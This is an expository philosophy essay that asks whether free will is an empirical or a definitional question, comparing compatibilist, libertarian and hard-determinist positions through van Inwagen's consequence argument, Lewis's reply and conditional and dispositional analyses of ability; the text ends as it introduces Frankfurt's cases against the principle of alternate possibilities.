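# Whether free will is an empirical or a definitional question: compatibilist, libertarian and hard-determinist positions compared

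## The question, the positions and the terms

Free will is the control that people usually think they have over their own choices. Most people are certain they have it but much less sure what it is. David Hume called its nature "the most contentious question of metaphysics" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will*). Most of the recent argument has been about determinism, roughly the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could have free will if determinism were true. They also disagree about what kind of question that is, and so about whether brain recordings, physics or a better definition could answer it.

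The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Allison, who is wondering whether to walk her dog. The dog needs the exercise, but it is cold out and she doesn't feel like going. If she stays on the sofa, it is hard to say whether her choice was free, even though it is an ordinary one.

A neuroscientist who asks this might want to know what happened in Allison's brain, such as whether the activity that led to her staying put began before she was aware of deciding. A philosopher might want to know whether "free" requires only that nothing stopped her and that she would have gone if she had decided to, or whether it must have been possible for her to decide the other way given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Her flatmate, who has to clean the carpet, wants to know whether Allison deserves the blame.

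The neuroscientist is asking an empirical question, because the answer depends on how the world is and observation can bear on it. The question of what "free" requires is, at least on its face, definitional, because the answer depends on what a word means. (A cook and a botanist who disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit need not disagree about its physical makeup.) The flatmate's question is normative, because it concerns what people ought to do or what they deserve. Answering one of these questions need not settle the others, so the flatmate could accept all the evidence from brain recordings and still be cross.

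Some questions don't fit any of these descriptions well. Experiments can't settle whether a person in a deterministic world could have the ability to act otherwise, because both sides can accept all the same observations. It doesn't follow that the question is about words. We can find out whether a large number is prime without doing an experiment, for example, and the answer is still a discovery about the number.

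The terms in this debate are unclear enough to sustain the suspicion that the dispute is about definitions. Peter van Inwagen, one of the best-known defenders of the view that determinism would rule out free will, advises philosophers to stop using the phrase "free will". He argues that philosophers should use a term either as everyone else does or with a precise technical definition, and that they do neither with "free will". The phrase is hard to avoid in practice, so it is best treated as a neutral name for whatever control over choices the parties are arguing about.

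### What determinism is

Determinism, at least, has exact definitions. Kadri Vihvelin sets out the two standard ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003). For the entailment definition, let S(t) be a complete description of the world at time t, and L a complete statement of the laws of nature. Determinism is the thesis that, for any two times t and t*, S(t) and L together logically entail S(t*). If determinism is true, the state of the world 100 million years ago, plus the laws, entails that Allison stays on the sofa this evening.

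The possible-worlds definition, from the philosophers David Lewis and John Earman, compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Determinism is true if any two possible worlds that have our laws and match exactly at one time also match at every other time. If determinism is true in this sense, Allison does not get up and look for the lead in any world with our laws and our history up to this afternoon. This definition is more demanding than the entailment definition, because any world that satisfies it also satisfies the entailment definition, but not the other way round.

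Both definitions concern the state of the whole world, because something outside a smaller region can later affect what happens inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Mary, who stays outside one night because a bright star catches her eye. A month earlier, that starlight had not yet entered the solar system, so even a perfect description of the solar system at that time would not settle what Mary does. Under both definitions, the state of the world this evening also fixes what happened this morning. Philosophers tend to ignore this backward direction, because people think of the past as settled and beyond their control, and the worry about freedom is that something beyond their control settles what they do now.

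Indeterminism is the denial of determinism, and it could be true in two ways. Some laws might be probabilistic, giving an event a chance of less than 1. Or the laws might not cover everything; human choices, for example, might fall outside them. Determinism can also be false in a way that makes no difference to worries about free will. The entry on causal determinism describes a world that is deterministic except that a few particles pop into existence once every thousand years within a vast region of space. Strictly, that world is indeterministic, but anyone who was worried about free will before hearing about the particles would have just as much reason to worry afterward.

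### Four things determinism is not

Whether the laws of nature fix the future is a separate question from whether anyone can calculate it, though people often define determinism in terms of prediction. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the famous version of that definition in 1820, when he wrote that an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one instant could work out the entire future. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, and no finite calculator inside the world can keep track of them, even if the laws are perfectly deterministic. Prediction can also succeed without determinism, since a lump of radium decays at a very steady rate even if the decay of each atom is a matter of chance.

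Fatalism is the view that certain things will happen no matter what anybody does. Determinism doesn't imply this, because what people do helps cause later events. If Allison had decided to go out, for example, she would have walked the dog. Another kind of fatalist argues that Allison must stay in, and so has no free will, simply because it is already true that she will stay in. Vihvelin reports that philosophers generally agree this is a mistake, since something can be true without being necessary or unavoidable. An argument that determinism threatens free will therefore should not rely on fatalist intuitions, which are easy to bring in without noticing.

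Determinism is also different from the claim that every event has a cause, although introductory material often equates them. In a teaching handout, Ted Sider defines determinism as the thesis that every event is the effect of some earlier one. But a cause need not guarantee its effect. A dose of radiation can cause a cancer even if it only made the cancer more likely, so every event could have a cause even if the laws of nature were probabilistic. Vihvelin observes that some older arguments for reconciling free will with determinism, such as R. E. Hobart's from 1934, depend on equating the two claims.

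Ordinary causes also do not guarantee their effects in the way determinism requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when a televised football game starts. He would not go if the phone rang with tragic news, an asteroid was about to hit the house, or he decided not to. Any list of causes that guaranteed the trip would need an open-ended clause saying that nothing gets in the way. This is one reason philosophers of science mostly describe determinism in terms of states of the world and laws rather than causes.

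Determinism is also distinct from physicalism, the thesis that everything is physical. A purely physical world might have probabilistic laws, and non-physical minds might obey deterministic ones. The existence of souls would therefore not rule out determinism unless souls were exempt from deterministic laws.

### The positions

Sider presents the problem as three claims that each look true but cannot all be true: people sometimes act of their own free will, determinism is true, and the two are incompatible. Each traditional position rejects one of these claims. Hard determinists accept determinism and the incompatibility, and conclude that no one has free will. Libertarians (the term is unrelated to the political movement) accept free will and the incompatibility, and conclude that determinism is false. Soft determinists accept free will and determinism, and deny the incompatibility.

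These labels combine claims of different kinds. Van Inwagen wrote in 1983 that he had no use for the three traditional terms (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *A Taxonomy of Free Will Positions*). He preferred to ask only whether it follows from determinism that no one has free will. Incompatibilists answer yes, and compatibilists answer no. Many compatibilists take no position on whether determinism is true. Strictly, a compatibilist need not even believe that people have free will, only that determinism would not rule it out.

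Hard determinists and libertarians both accept the conditional that if determinism is true, no one has free will, but they disagree about whether determinism is in fact true. Most philosophers think that determinism, if true, is only contingently true, meaning it could have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers from this that its truth is a matter for scientific investigation. Science may not be able to settle the matter, though, and physicists have not yet agreed on an answer. If they found that determinism is true, libertarians would have to give up either free will or the conditional, while compatibilists would not have to give up anything.

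Discovering that determinism is false would not by itself settle the dispute between libertarians and hard determinists. Libertarianism requires indeterminism in the making of choices, not just somewhere in nature. A hard determinist could also adopt what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls near determinism, the thesis that large objects, including human bodies, obey deterministic laws even if the particles inside them do not.

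Two further positions deny free will without depending on determinism. The philosopher Derk Pereboom developed hard incompatibilism, which concerns the free will needed for basic desert. A person deserves blame in the basic sense if they deserve it just for having knowingly done wrong, and not because blaming them will improve their behaviour or deter anyone else. Hard incompatibilists hold that people lack this kind of free will whether determinism is true or the only indeterminism is the kind that physics describes. Impossibilism makes the stronger claim that free will is impossible for beings like us in any world, deterministic or not.

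| Position | Would determinism rule out free will? | Is determinism true? | Do people have free will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard determinism | Yes | Yes, or near enough | No |
| Libertarianism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compatibilism | No | No commitment | Usually yes |
| Soft determinism (a form of compatibilism) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard incompatibilism | Yes, the kind that basic desert needs | No commitment | Not that kind |
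| Impossibilism | Free will is impossible with or without it | No commitment | No, and they could not |

The last two positions in the table, hard incompatibilism and impossibilism, are closer than they look. According to *Constructive Dilemma Arguments for the Impossibility of Free Will*, anyone who thinks human free will is incompatible with both determinism and indeterminism seems committed to impossibilism, because every world is either deterministic or indeterministic. Hard incompatibilists can avoid this only because their claim about indeterminism leaves room for a different sort, in some other world, that would give people the control they lack in ours.

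### Where impossibilism goes missing

The obvious way to define incompatibilism is as the denial of compatibilism. On this approach, compatibilism is the claim that determinism and free will coexist in at least one possible world, and incompatibilism is the claim that they coexist in none, so exactly one of them must be true.

Suppose the impossibilist is right that no possible world contains free will. Then no deterministic world contains it, so incompatibilism is true, even though determinism has nothing to do with why free will is absent. Vihvelin objects that incompatibilists have traditionally made a stronger claim, that if determinism were true, people would lack free will *because* it was true. Under the plain-denial definition, someone who thinks determinism destroys free will and someone who thinks determinism is irrelevant to it both count as incompatibilists, so the label doesn't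 show that they disagree.

Vihvelin's remedy is to include the possibility of free will in both definitions. Compatibilists and incompatibilists then agree that free will is possible, but compatibilists hold that some of the possible worlds containing it are deterministic, while incompatibilists hold that none are. The two views still cannot both be true, but both are now false if impossibilism is true.

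Mickelson (2015), in *A critique of Vihvelin’s Three-fold Classification*, accepts Vihvelin's complaint but rejects the proposed solution. The new definition omits the word "because", which it was meant to capture. Whether two things can exist together is a different question from whether one undermines the other. The new scheme also leaves out some philosophers it should include. A philosopher could think that deterministic laws destroy free will and that the laws of nature could not have been anything but deterministic. That philosopher would be an impossibilist on incompatibilist grounds, which Vihvelin's scheme treats as a contradiction.

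Mickelson seems to be right here, and incompatibilism is best defined as the view that determinism, if true, would be what rules out free will. Earlier writers were not wrong to use the term differently. Mickelson traces the first printed use of "incompatibilist" to Keith Lehrer's 1960 dissertation, where it meant roughly just the denial of compatibilism, and van Inwagen later popularised it in that sense. Problems arise when writers slide between the two senses. In a later chapter on the terms, Mickelson argues that their ambiguity has led to errors as serious as confusing correlation with causation, and to apparent stalemates that are not real.

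### Free will or moral responsibility

The same words are ambiguous in a second way, because some authors define the positions by free will and others by moral responsibility. Van Inwagen's definition of the free-will thesis, which Piippo (2011) quotes, does not mention blame. It requires only that we have done something that we were, at some earlier point, able to refrain from doing. But Vihvelin notes that many contemporary writers, including Pereboom, now use "compatibilism" and "incompatibilism" for claims about moral responsibility, or about whatever freedom responsibility depends on.

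Whether the positions are defined by free will or by moral responsibility can change which position a person holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Martin Fischer holds that determinism would rule out the control that free will requires but not the weaker control that responsibility requires, so he is an incompatibilist about free will and a compatibilist about responsibility. Someone could also hold, for purely ethical reasons, that people have free will and that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything. Defining the positions by responsibility adds a normative question to the question about abilities and laws, so two authors who both say "compatibilism is true" may mean different things.

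### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers' *Free will* reports philosophers' answers to a survey conducted in October and November 2020. The survey went to 7,685 philosophers, mostly faculty in English-speaking countries along with some who publish in English elsewhere, and 23% completed it. Of the 1,758 who answered the question on free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% "no free will". In a narrower group of departments where the two years can be compared, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1% in 2009 to 62.8% in 2020.

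The survey's options did not distinguish all the positions. "No free will" combines hard determinists, hard incompatibilists and impossibilists, who disagree about whether determinism matters at all. The shares also depend a good deal on who answers. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion who accepted or rejected libertarianism, more than half accepted it.

Respondents could also object to the question itself, but only 2.5% called it too unclear to answer, and another 1% answered that there is no fact of the matter. This is weak evidence against the idea that the dispute is merely verbal, since a philosopher who thinks the answer depends entirely on the meaning of "free" may have a firm opinion about what it means and so choose "compatibilism".

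## The argument that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise

The best-known argument for incompatibilism is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen put in its standard form. If determinism is true, everything people do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world in the remote past. Nobody has any say over what happened before they were born, or over the laws of nature. So nobody has any say over what follows from these things, including everything anybody does.

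Van Inwagen recalls in *Thinking about Free Will* that the argument came to him in 1965, when a fellow graduate student told him that most philosophers thought free will and determinism were compatible. He later had great trouble getting it into a journal because referees thought its conclusion was known to be false. He published it in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975) and developed it in a book, *An Essay on Free Will* (1983).

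Van Inwagen first thought about the problem in terms of possible futures. Suppose a prisoner in a deterministic world is able to escape from her cell but is going to stay in it. The actual past and the actual laws of nature allow only one future, and in that future she stays. So any future in which she escapes must break off abruptly from the actual past, have a different past all the way back to the Big Bang, or have different laws of nature. Van Inwagen thinks she obviously can't bring about any of these futures.

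If the argument is sound, determinism removes the ability to do otherwise. Philosophers who think moral responsibility doesn't require that ability can accept this conclusion with little concern.

### The formal version

The formal version needs a little notation. "□p" means that p is logically necessary. "p → q" means "if p then q" in a weak sense, in which it is false only when p is true and q is false. "Np" means that p is true and that nobody has, or has ever had, a choice about it. Van Inwagen proposed two rules for reasoning with N:

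- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Alpha amounts to the claim that nobody has a choice about a logical truth. Van Inwagen illustrated beta with the example of the sun exploding in the year 2000. If nobody has a choice about whether it explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends.

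Consider Allison again, who stays on the sofa instead of walking her dog. Let P be the proposition that she stays on the sofa this evening, H a complete description of the world at some moment before there were any people, and L a complete statement of the laws of nature. The derivation, which Vihvelin sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts by supposing that determinism is true:

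1. □((H & L) → P). This is what determinism implies about Allison's evening.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This is line 1 rearranged by ordinary logic.
3. N(H → (L → P)). From line 2, by alpha.
4. NH. Premise: no one has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P). From lines 3 and 4, by beta.
6. NL. Premise: no one has a choice about the laws.
7. NP. From lines 5 and 6, by beta.

So nobody, including Allison, has or ever had a choice about whether she stays in. The same reasoning applies when P is any other true proposition, so if determinism is true, nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

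The argument's premises are that H and L are true and that nobody has a choice about them. Beta is supposed to transfer that lack of choice from the premises to the conclusion. This reasoning is easy to confuse with the fatalist's mistake of treating whatever is true as necessary, but it doesn't rely on that assumption.

Strictly, the argument establishes a little less than incompatibilism. Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, notes that it shows only that, as things actually are, either determinism is false or no one has free will. Incompatibilism is a claim about every possible world, so an incompatibilist needs the premises about the past and the laws to be necessary truths, which affects what kind of claims they are.

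### The coin that nobody tosses

Some early critics rejected beta because, they said, "Allison is able to go out" just means something like "if she tried to go out, she would". On that reading the premises are true, since she would fail if she tried to change the past or the laws of nature, but the conclusion is false. Incompatibilists replied that beta was more plausible than any such account of ability, and the debate made little progress for some years.

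In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a problem with beta that doesn't depend on any compatibilist account of ability. They started from agglomeration, the principle that if no one has a choice about p and no one has a choice about q, then no one has a choice about the conjunction "p and q". Hausmann (2025) shows in *How to Make Beta Better* that agglomeration follows from alpha and beta. It is a logical truth that p → (q → (p & q)), so by alpha no one has a choice about it. If Np is also true, beta gives N(q → (p & q)). If Nq is true as well, beta gives N(p & q).

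But agglomeration is false. Suppose someone could toss a fair coin but doesn't. The coin does not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of its not landing tails. But the person did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, since if they had tossed it, it would have landed one way or the other. Alpha is very hard to doubt, so beta must be invalid. Van Inwagen conceded this in 2000.

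The coin also provides a counterexample to beta that does not rely on agglomeration, as in Gustafsson's *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* (2017). Nobody can ensure that the coin lands heads, so nobody has a choice about its not landing heads. The conditional "if the coin does not land heads, then nobody tosses it" would be false only if someone tossed the coin and it landed tails. Nobody can ensure that either, so nobody has a choice about the conditional. By beta, nobody has a choice about whether anyone tosses the coin, which is absurd.

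Merlussi's *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) qualifies the result. The counterexample depends on there being no fact about how the coin would have landed. On Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, either "it would have landed heads" or "it would not have landed heads" must be true, even if nobody could know which. If the coin would have landed heads, its owner was able to do something that would have resulted in heads, and so did have a choice about that. Merlussi shows that beta is valid on Stalnaker's theory. But it would be awkward if the case against compatibilism depended on there being a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed.

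### Repairing the rule

Van Inwagen himself repaired the argument by changing what N means. On the original reading, having a choice about p requires being able to ensure that p is false. He now calls a proposition untouchable if it is true and no human being has ever been able to do anything such that, if they did it, the proposition *might* be false. The counterexample then fails, because the proposition that the coin doesn't land heads is not untouchable: the coin's owner could toss it, and then it might land heads.

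Van Inwagen was less confident in the repaired rule than he had once been in the original, but Hausmann proves that the repaired rule is valid, given some modest assumptions about the logic of counterfactuals (conditionals about what would have happened). To see why, suppose that p would still be true whatever anyone did, out of all the things people are able to do, and that the same holds for "if p then q". Then, whatever anyone did, both would be true together, and so q would be true.

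Another repair keeps the original N but uses a rule that David Widerker proposed in 1987, on which Nq follows from Np only if p logically entails q. The argument becomes shorter: no one has a choice about H & L, H & L entails that Allison stays in, and so no one has a choice about whether she stays in. The coin is not a counterexample to this rule, because its failure to land heads doesn't entail that nobody tossed it. But the premise is now that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws *taken together*, and the coin example shows that this doesn't follow from having no choice about each separately. Hausmann's proof closes this gap for anyone who uses van Inwagen's new definition, under which agglomeration is valid again.

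There is some reason to adopt that definition. Waldrop considers the reading on which a person can render p false if she is able to do something such that, if she did it, p *would* be false. Suppose Sally tosses a coin and it lands heads. On most theories of counterfactuals, it follows that if she tossed it, it would land heads. On this reading, she could then render it false that the coin doesn't land heads, even though tossing a coin doesn't give anyone control over how it lands.

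So the new, more demanding N makes the logic work, but it also makes the premises stronger. The incompatibilist now has to claim that nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the remote past or the laws *might* have been different. The new definition also strays from ordinary speech. Hausmann points out that a barber who shaves himself is thereby "able to falsify" every falsehood, including 2 + 2 = 5. David Lewis, the argument's most influential critic, thought such oddities didn't matter, because a technical term only has to work within the argument. Benjamin Schnieder objected that the argument is striking mainly because its premises sound right in plain English. Schnieder has a point, because most people would agree that they have no choice about the laws of nature, but it is less clear that they would be agreeing to the premise the argument needs.

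### Lewis on breaking the laws

Lewis made his case in the 1981 paper "Are We Free to Break the Laws?". Van Inwagen considers it "the finest essay that has ever been written in defense of compatibilism", as quoted in a review of his book *Thinking about Free Will* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

Lewis imagines that determinism is true and that he kept his hand down during a vote, although he was able to raise it. If he had raised it, either the remote past or the laws of nature would have been different. The compatibilist therefore seems to be saying that he could have changed the past or the laws, which is absurd.

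Lewis's reply is that this confuses two claims about ability:

- **The strong claim:** I am able to break a law of nature.
- **The weak claim:** I am able to do something such that, if I had done it, something would have broken a law.

Lewis thinks the strong claim is false, and that compatibilists need only the weak one.

On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, if Allison had got up off the sofa, history would have run exactly as it did until shortly before her decision. Then some small event that the actual laws rule out would have occurred (perhaps a neuron firing when it shouldn't have), and everything would have gone on normally from there until she was out in the cold with the dog. Her getting up would not itself have broken a law of nature, and it would not have caused the earlier event in her brain, which would already have happened. Strictly speaking, a law can't be broken, so the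 claim is that one of the actual laws would not have been a law.

Some philosophers reject this theory and hold the laws constant when evaluating counterfactuals. On their view, if Allison had got up, the past would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. Vihvelin points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Lewis's reply works here too, because "the past would have been different" doesn't mean "she would have *caused* the past to be different". She adds that if determinism is true, one of these strange-sounding counterfactuals has to be true, whatever anyone thinks about free will.

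Lewis seems to have shown that compatibilists aren't committed to anything absurd, but not that Allison was able to go out. Beebee and Mele, in *Humean Compatibilism*, complain that he neither explains what he means by "ability" nor gives any reason to accept the weak claim. (He later sketched an account of ability based on the absence of obstacles, found in his papers after his death, according to Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle in *Nihil Obstat*.) Vihvelin, a compatibilist, grants that it is natural to think the past and the laws limit us more simply, so that we can do only what wouldn't require them to have been different. If that is right, determinism removes the ability to do otherwise.

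### What the examples support

Van Inwagen defends his premises mostly with examples. Fischer (1986), in *Van Inwagen on Free Will*, argues that the examples support only weaker claims that a compatibilist can accept.

In one of them, a bureaucrat orders an engineer to build a spaceship that travels faster than light. When the engineer replies that this is against the laws of nature, the bureaucrat says he's sure that someone clever and hard-working will find a way. The bureaucrat is clearly being ridiculous. But building the ship would cause events that break the laws, so the example supports only the claim that nobody can do something that would itself break a law or cause something else to. To rule out Allison's getting up, the argument needs the further claim that nobody can do anything such that, had they done it, a law would have been broken at some point, even if earlier and by something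 else.

The same point applies to the past. Van Inwagen observes that nobody can now make it false that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588. Fischer agrees, but he thinks this may be because the Armada would still have lost if people today had done any of the other things they can do. It doesn't follow that, whenever people could have done something else, the past would have been exactly the same if they had done it.

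Van Inwagen anticipated this kind of criticism with an argument of the same form, which concludes that he could not have visited the star Arcturus half an hour ago because it was too far away to reach in his lifetime without traveling faster than light. He said that anyone who rejects a premise of the original argument must explain why the matching premise about Arcturus still looks true. Fischer's distinction explains this, since getting to Arcturus in time would itself have broken a law of nature, while raising a hand at an ordinary speed would not. A compatibilist can therefore accept the argument about Arcturus and reject the one about the hand.

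Fischer claims to have shown only that van Inwagen's argument is incomplete, not that its premises are false. An incompatibilist could reply that the stronger claims are plausible enough without examples. Van Inwagen (2025) more or less gives this reply in *Ginet's Principle*, whose title refers to Carl Ginet's slogan, "Our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past."

Van Inwagen also tries to show vividly what follows from denying that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise. Suppose that at 5:00 p.m. the past and the laws of nature already settle that Tim will have a third martini at 7:07. Someone who says that Tim can still stop at two is saying that he can do something he will not do unless a causally impossible event happens first. Or suppose you believe determinism has settled that you will answer "Yes" to an important question next week, and a friend begs you to promise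 to answer "No". You might well reply that you couldn't keep that promise, because something causally impossible would have to happen first. Van Inwagen is not sure what someone who believes in both free will and determinism should say instead.

A fairly good answer is that it is dishonest to promise something you are sure you won't do, even if you are able to do it. Refusing to promise therefore doesn't show that you lack the ability.

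Van Inwagen himself offers the compatibilist a comparison. Suppose the past and the laws settle that a certain window pane will never break. The pane would still break if someone threw a brick at it, and in that case the past and the laws would not have settled that it never breaks. Nobody finds this puzzling. He thinks a compatibilist can accept the odd-sounding consequences about Tim in the same way. He concludes that "there's no resolving this issue", and that philosophers can only weigh the disadvantages of each position.

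### Laws as summaries

Lewis's weak claim would be easier to believe if the laws of nature didn't constrain people. Beebee and Mele defend a version of compatibilism on which the laws don't constrain us, based on a view of laws that goes back to Hume's suspicion of necessary connections. On this Humean view, laws are the true generalisations that summarise the whole history of the world with the best combination of simplicity and information, and they don't make anything happen.

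Beebee and Mele imagine a cosmic scribe who writes down everything that happens until the end of the world. A pattern expert then finds that the early entries, together with a few generalisations that held throughout, entail all the rest, and concludes that the world was deterministic. But at any point before the end, nothing that had happened so far guaranteed that the same patterns would continue.

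Suppose Fred will have toast for breakfast tomorrow. Most philosophers agree that this fact alone doesn't stop him from skipping breakfast. On the Humean view, the laws of nature are partly made up of facts like this one, so they don't stop him either. If he had skipped breakfast, the laws would have been slightly different. On this view, the premise that no one has a choice about the laws is therefore false, and the consequence argument fails even though the past is fixed.

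This reply isn't available to anyone who accepts David Armstrong's view that a law is a relation between properties, such that having one property necessitates having another. On that view, the laws are already in place this evening, and holding the past fixed means holding them fixed too. Beebee and Mele argue only that compatibilists who accept Humeanism can give this reply, not that Humeanism is true.

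The way out also looks too generous. If the laws don't limit what Fred can do, then he can move his arm faster than light and jump over Manchester Town Hall in a single bound. Beebee and Mele accept this, but say that it is true only in a very thin sense of "can". They compare two model rockets, one well made and one badly made, that both get destroyed before anyone launches them. There are at least three ways to ask whether each rocket can clear the Town Hall:

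- If we hold both the past and the laws fixed, neither rocket can, because neither ever leaves the ground.
- If we hold only the past fixed, both can.
- If we ask what would have happened in a launch, the well-made rocket can and the badly made one can't.

Using something like the last sense, they can say that Fred can raise his arm but can't raise it faster than light. He could decide to do either, but he would succeed only in the first case.

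The compatibilist reply now depends mainly on an account of ability, not on the Humean view of laws. In the abstract of a later paper, *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee argues that Lewis's view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that people can perform miracles. She thinks he needs a broadly conditional account of abilities to rule this out, and incompatibilists tend to reject accounts of that sort.

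### Which premises an experiment could test

The consequence argument is about what would follow if determinism were true. Physics could bear on whether determinism is true, but a finding that it is false would not make the argument any better or worse.

The premises about the past and the laws each have a version everyone accepts and a version they argue about. Experiments bear mainly on the accepted versions. For example, according to Vihvelin, the leading view among philosophers of science is that causes come before their effects as a contingent matter. Evidence of backward causation would therefore count against the accepted claim that nobody can causally affect the past. It is much harder to think of an experiment that would show whether Allison could have done something she would have done only if the past had been different.

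| Claim | What it depends on | Could an experiment bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism is true | What the laws of nature are like | Yes, but the argument only supposes it |
| Rule alpha is valid | The logic of "no choice" | No |
| Rule beta is valid | How N is defined, and the logic of counterfactuals | No |
| No one can cause the past to have been different | The direction of causation | Yes, in principle |
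| No one can do anything such that, had they done it, the past would have been different | What "can" requires | No |
| No one can do anything that would itself break a law, or cause something else to | What laws are | Only by showing which acts these would be |
| No one can do anything such that, had they done it, the laws would have been different | What "can" requires, and whether laws govern events or summarise them | No |

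The dispute is partly about whether laws govern events or merely summarise them. That question does not concern the meaning of "can", and the scribe's list of events could not settle it. Van Inwagen regards his premises about the past and the laws as substantive metaphysical claims, necessary if true at all, rather than as truths about concepts.

The meaning of "can" does matter, though. Two people who disagree about whether the well-made rocket could clear the Town Hall might resolve their disagreement by discovering that they are holding different things fixed. Compatibilists and incompatibilists already know that they hold different things fixed when they ask whether Allison could have gone out, but they still disagree about which question is relevant to free will.

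## Compatibilist accounts of freedom

After rejecting the consequence argument, compatibilists still have to explain what freedom is. They have offered a series of accounts, most of which began as attempts to correct an earlier one by which some unfree people would count as free.

### Doing what one wants

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that a free man is one who is not hindered from doing what he has the will, strength and wit to do. He saw no conflict between liberty and necessity. His example was water, which runs down a channel both freely and necessarily. A century later David Hume defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will", and thought that everyone had it except prisoners in chains. On both definitions, a person stays on the sofa freely if she wants to stay there and nothing would have stopped her from leaving, no matter what made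 her want to stay.

A. J. Ayer's *Freedom and Necessity* (1954), a well-known modern version, argues that the opposite of freedom is constraint, not causation. Someone who obeys a man with a pistol is constrained, as is someone so strongly influenced by another person that he obeys without deliberating. A kleptomaniac isn't free either, because he would steal even if he resolved not to, whereas an ordinary thief who resolved not to steal wouldn't. Both thefts have causes, but only certain sorts of cause make an action unfree. Ayer answered the objection that all causes equally necessitate their effects by saying that causes and effects merely occur together in regular ways, and that causes "compel" only in a metaphorical sense.

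Ayer intended his account of freedom to describe what people already mean by the word, so the account could be wrong. He objected to earlier philosophers' definition of freedom as the consciousness of necessity, because anyone can reconcile freedom with determinism by changing what "freedom" means. He compared this to using "horse" to mean "sparrow", which wouldn't prove that horses have wings.

### What "could have" means

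Ayer agreed that people act freely only if they could have acted otherwise. He and G. E. Moore, among others, took "Allison could have gone out" to mean, at least in part, "Allison would have gone out if she had chosen to". This conditional can be true in a deterministic world, because it concerns what would have happened if her choice, and therefore something before it, had been different.

Roderick Chisholm and others objected that the conditional leaves out whether she could have chosen to. Gary Watson, introducing a 1982 collection of papers on free will, makes the general point that if a person's doing one thing depends on her doing another, she can do the first only if she can do the second.

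The standard counterexample comes from Keith Lehrer's *Cans Without Ifs* (1968). Someone offers Lehrer a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he can't bring himself to choose one. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, but he couldn't have taken one, because he couldn't have made that choice.

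Lehrer also gave the argument a logical form, using three claims:

- He would have taken a red candy if he had chosen to.
- He could have taken one only if he had chosen to.
- He did not choose to.

The last two claims entail that he could not have taken a candy. If the first claim meant that he could have, the three claims would contradict each other. But the candy story seems to describe a situation in which all three are true, so "he would have if he had chosen to" doesn't mean "he could have".

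Bruce Aune replied that someone who accepts the conditional analysis will deny that the three claims are consistent. Lehrer answered with a more fanciful but logically possible case, in which a demon has put a device in his brain that paralyses him whenever he fails to choose a certain action. Lehrer's argument seems stronger, since it's hard to think of a reason, other than a wish to save the analysis, to say that the man with the aversion was able to take the candy.

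The obvious fix is to add that the person could also have chosen differently. But if "could have chosen" means "would have chosen, if he had chosen to choose", the same problem arises for the earlier choice. If it means something else, the compatibilist still has to explain what. The conditional analysis was a claim about meaning, and the candy example refuted it because most speakers would describe the example in the same way.

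### Abilities as dispositions

More recent compatibilists, including Michael Smith, Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin, think that abilities are dispositions like fragility, or bundles of them. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, and a person keeps the ability to walk while sitting. Determinism doesn't make unbroken glasses any less fragile, so on this view it shouldn't take away unused abilities either.

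This differs from the conditional analysis by holding a thing's relevant intrinsic properties fixed. Suppose a sorcerer would turn a glass into steel the instant anything struck it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but it is still fragile because of its current structure. So the right test is whether it would break if something struck it and it *kept* that structure. Vihvelin's 2004 account applies the same test to people. Roughly, Allison is able to go out if she has some intrinsic properties such that, if she tried to go out and kept those properties, her trying and the properties would together cause her to go.

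Vihvelin also treats the ability to choose for reasons as a bundle of dispositions, which helps explain the red candy case. The man's hands work, but he isn't disposed to choose on the basis of his reasons where red candy is concerned.

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2014), List gives an example that counts against the dispositional account. A pianist can generally play a certain Beethoven sonata flawlessly, but freezes under the pressure of an audition. She still has the disposition to play it well, but she couldn't have done so at the audition in the sense that matters for blaming her.

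The dispositionalist can add a further condition, that nothing gets in the way of using the ability. An incompatibilist will then say that in a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature always get in the way of whatever people don't do. The dispositionalist can reasonably reply that nobody thinks the past and the laws get in the way of a glass's breaking just because they determine that it will stay in the cupboard. The account identifies a familiar kind of ability that is compatible with determinism, but since we don't blame glasses for what they do, the comparison doesn't show that this is the kind of ability responsibility requires.

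### Black and Jones

Philosophers on both sides had mostly assumed that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it was false.

Frankfurt began with the examples that make the principle of alternate possibilities attractive. When someone acts under coercion, hypnosis or an inner compulsion, the circumstance that leaves them no alternative also makes them act. He thought that these people are excused because of what made them act, not because they had no alternative. To show this, he needed a case in which something removes a person's alternatives but plays no part in what they do.

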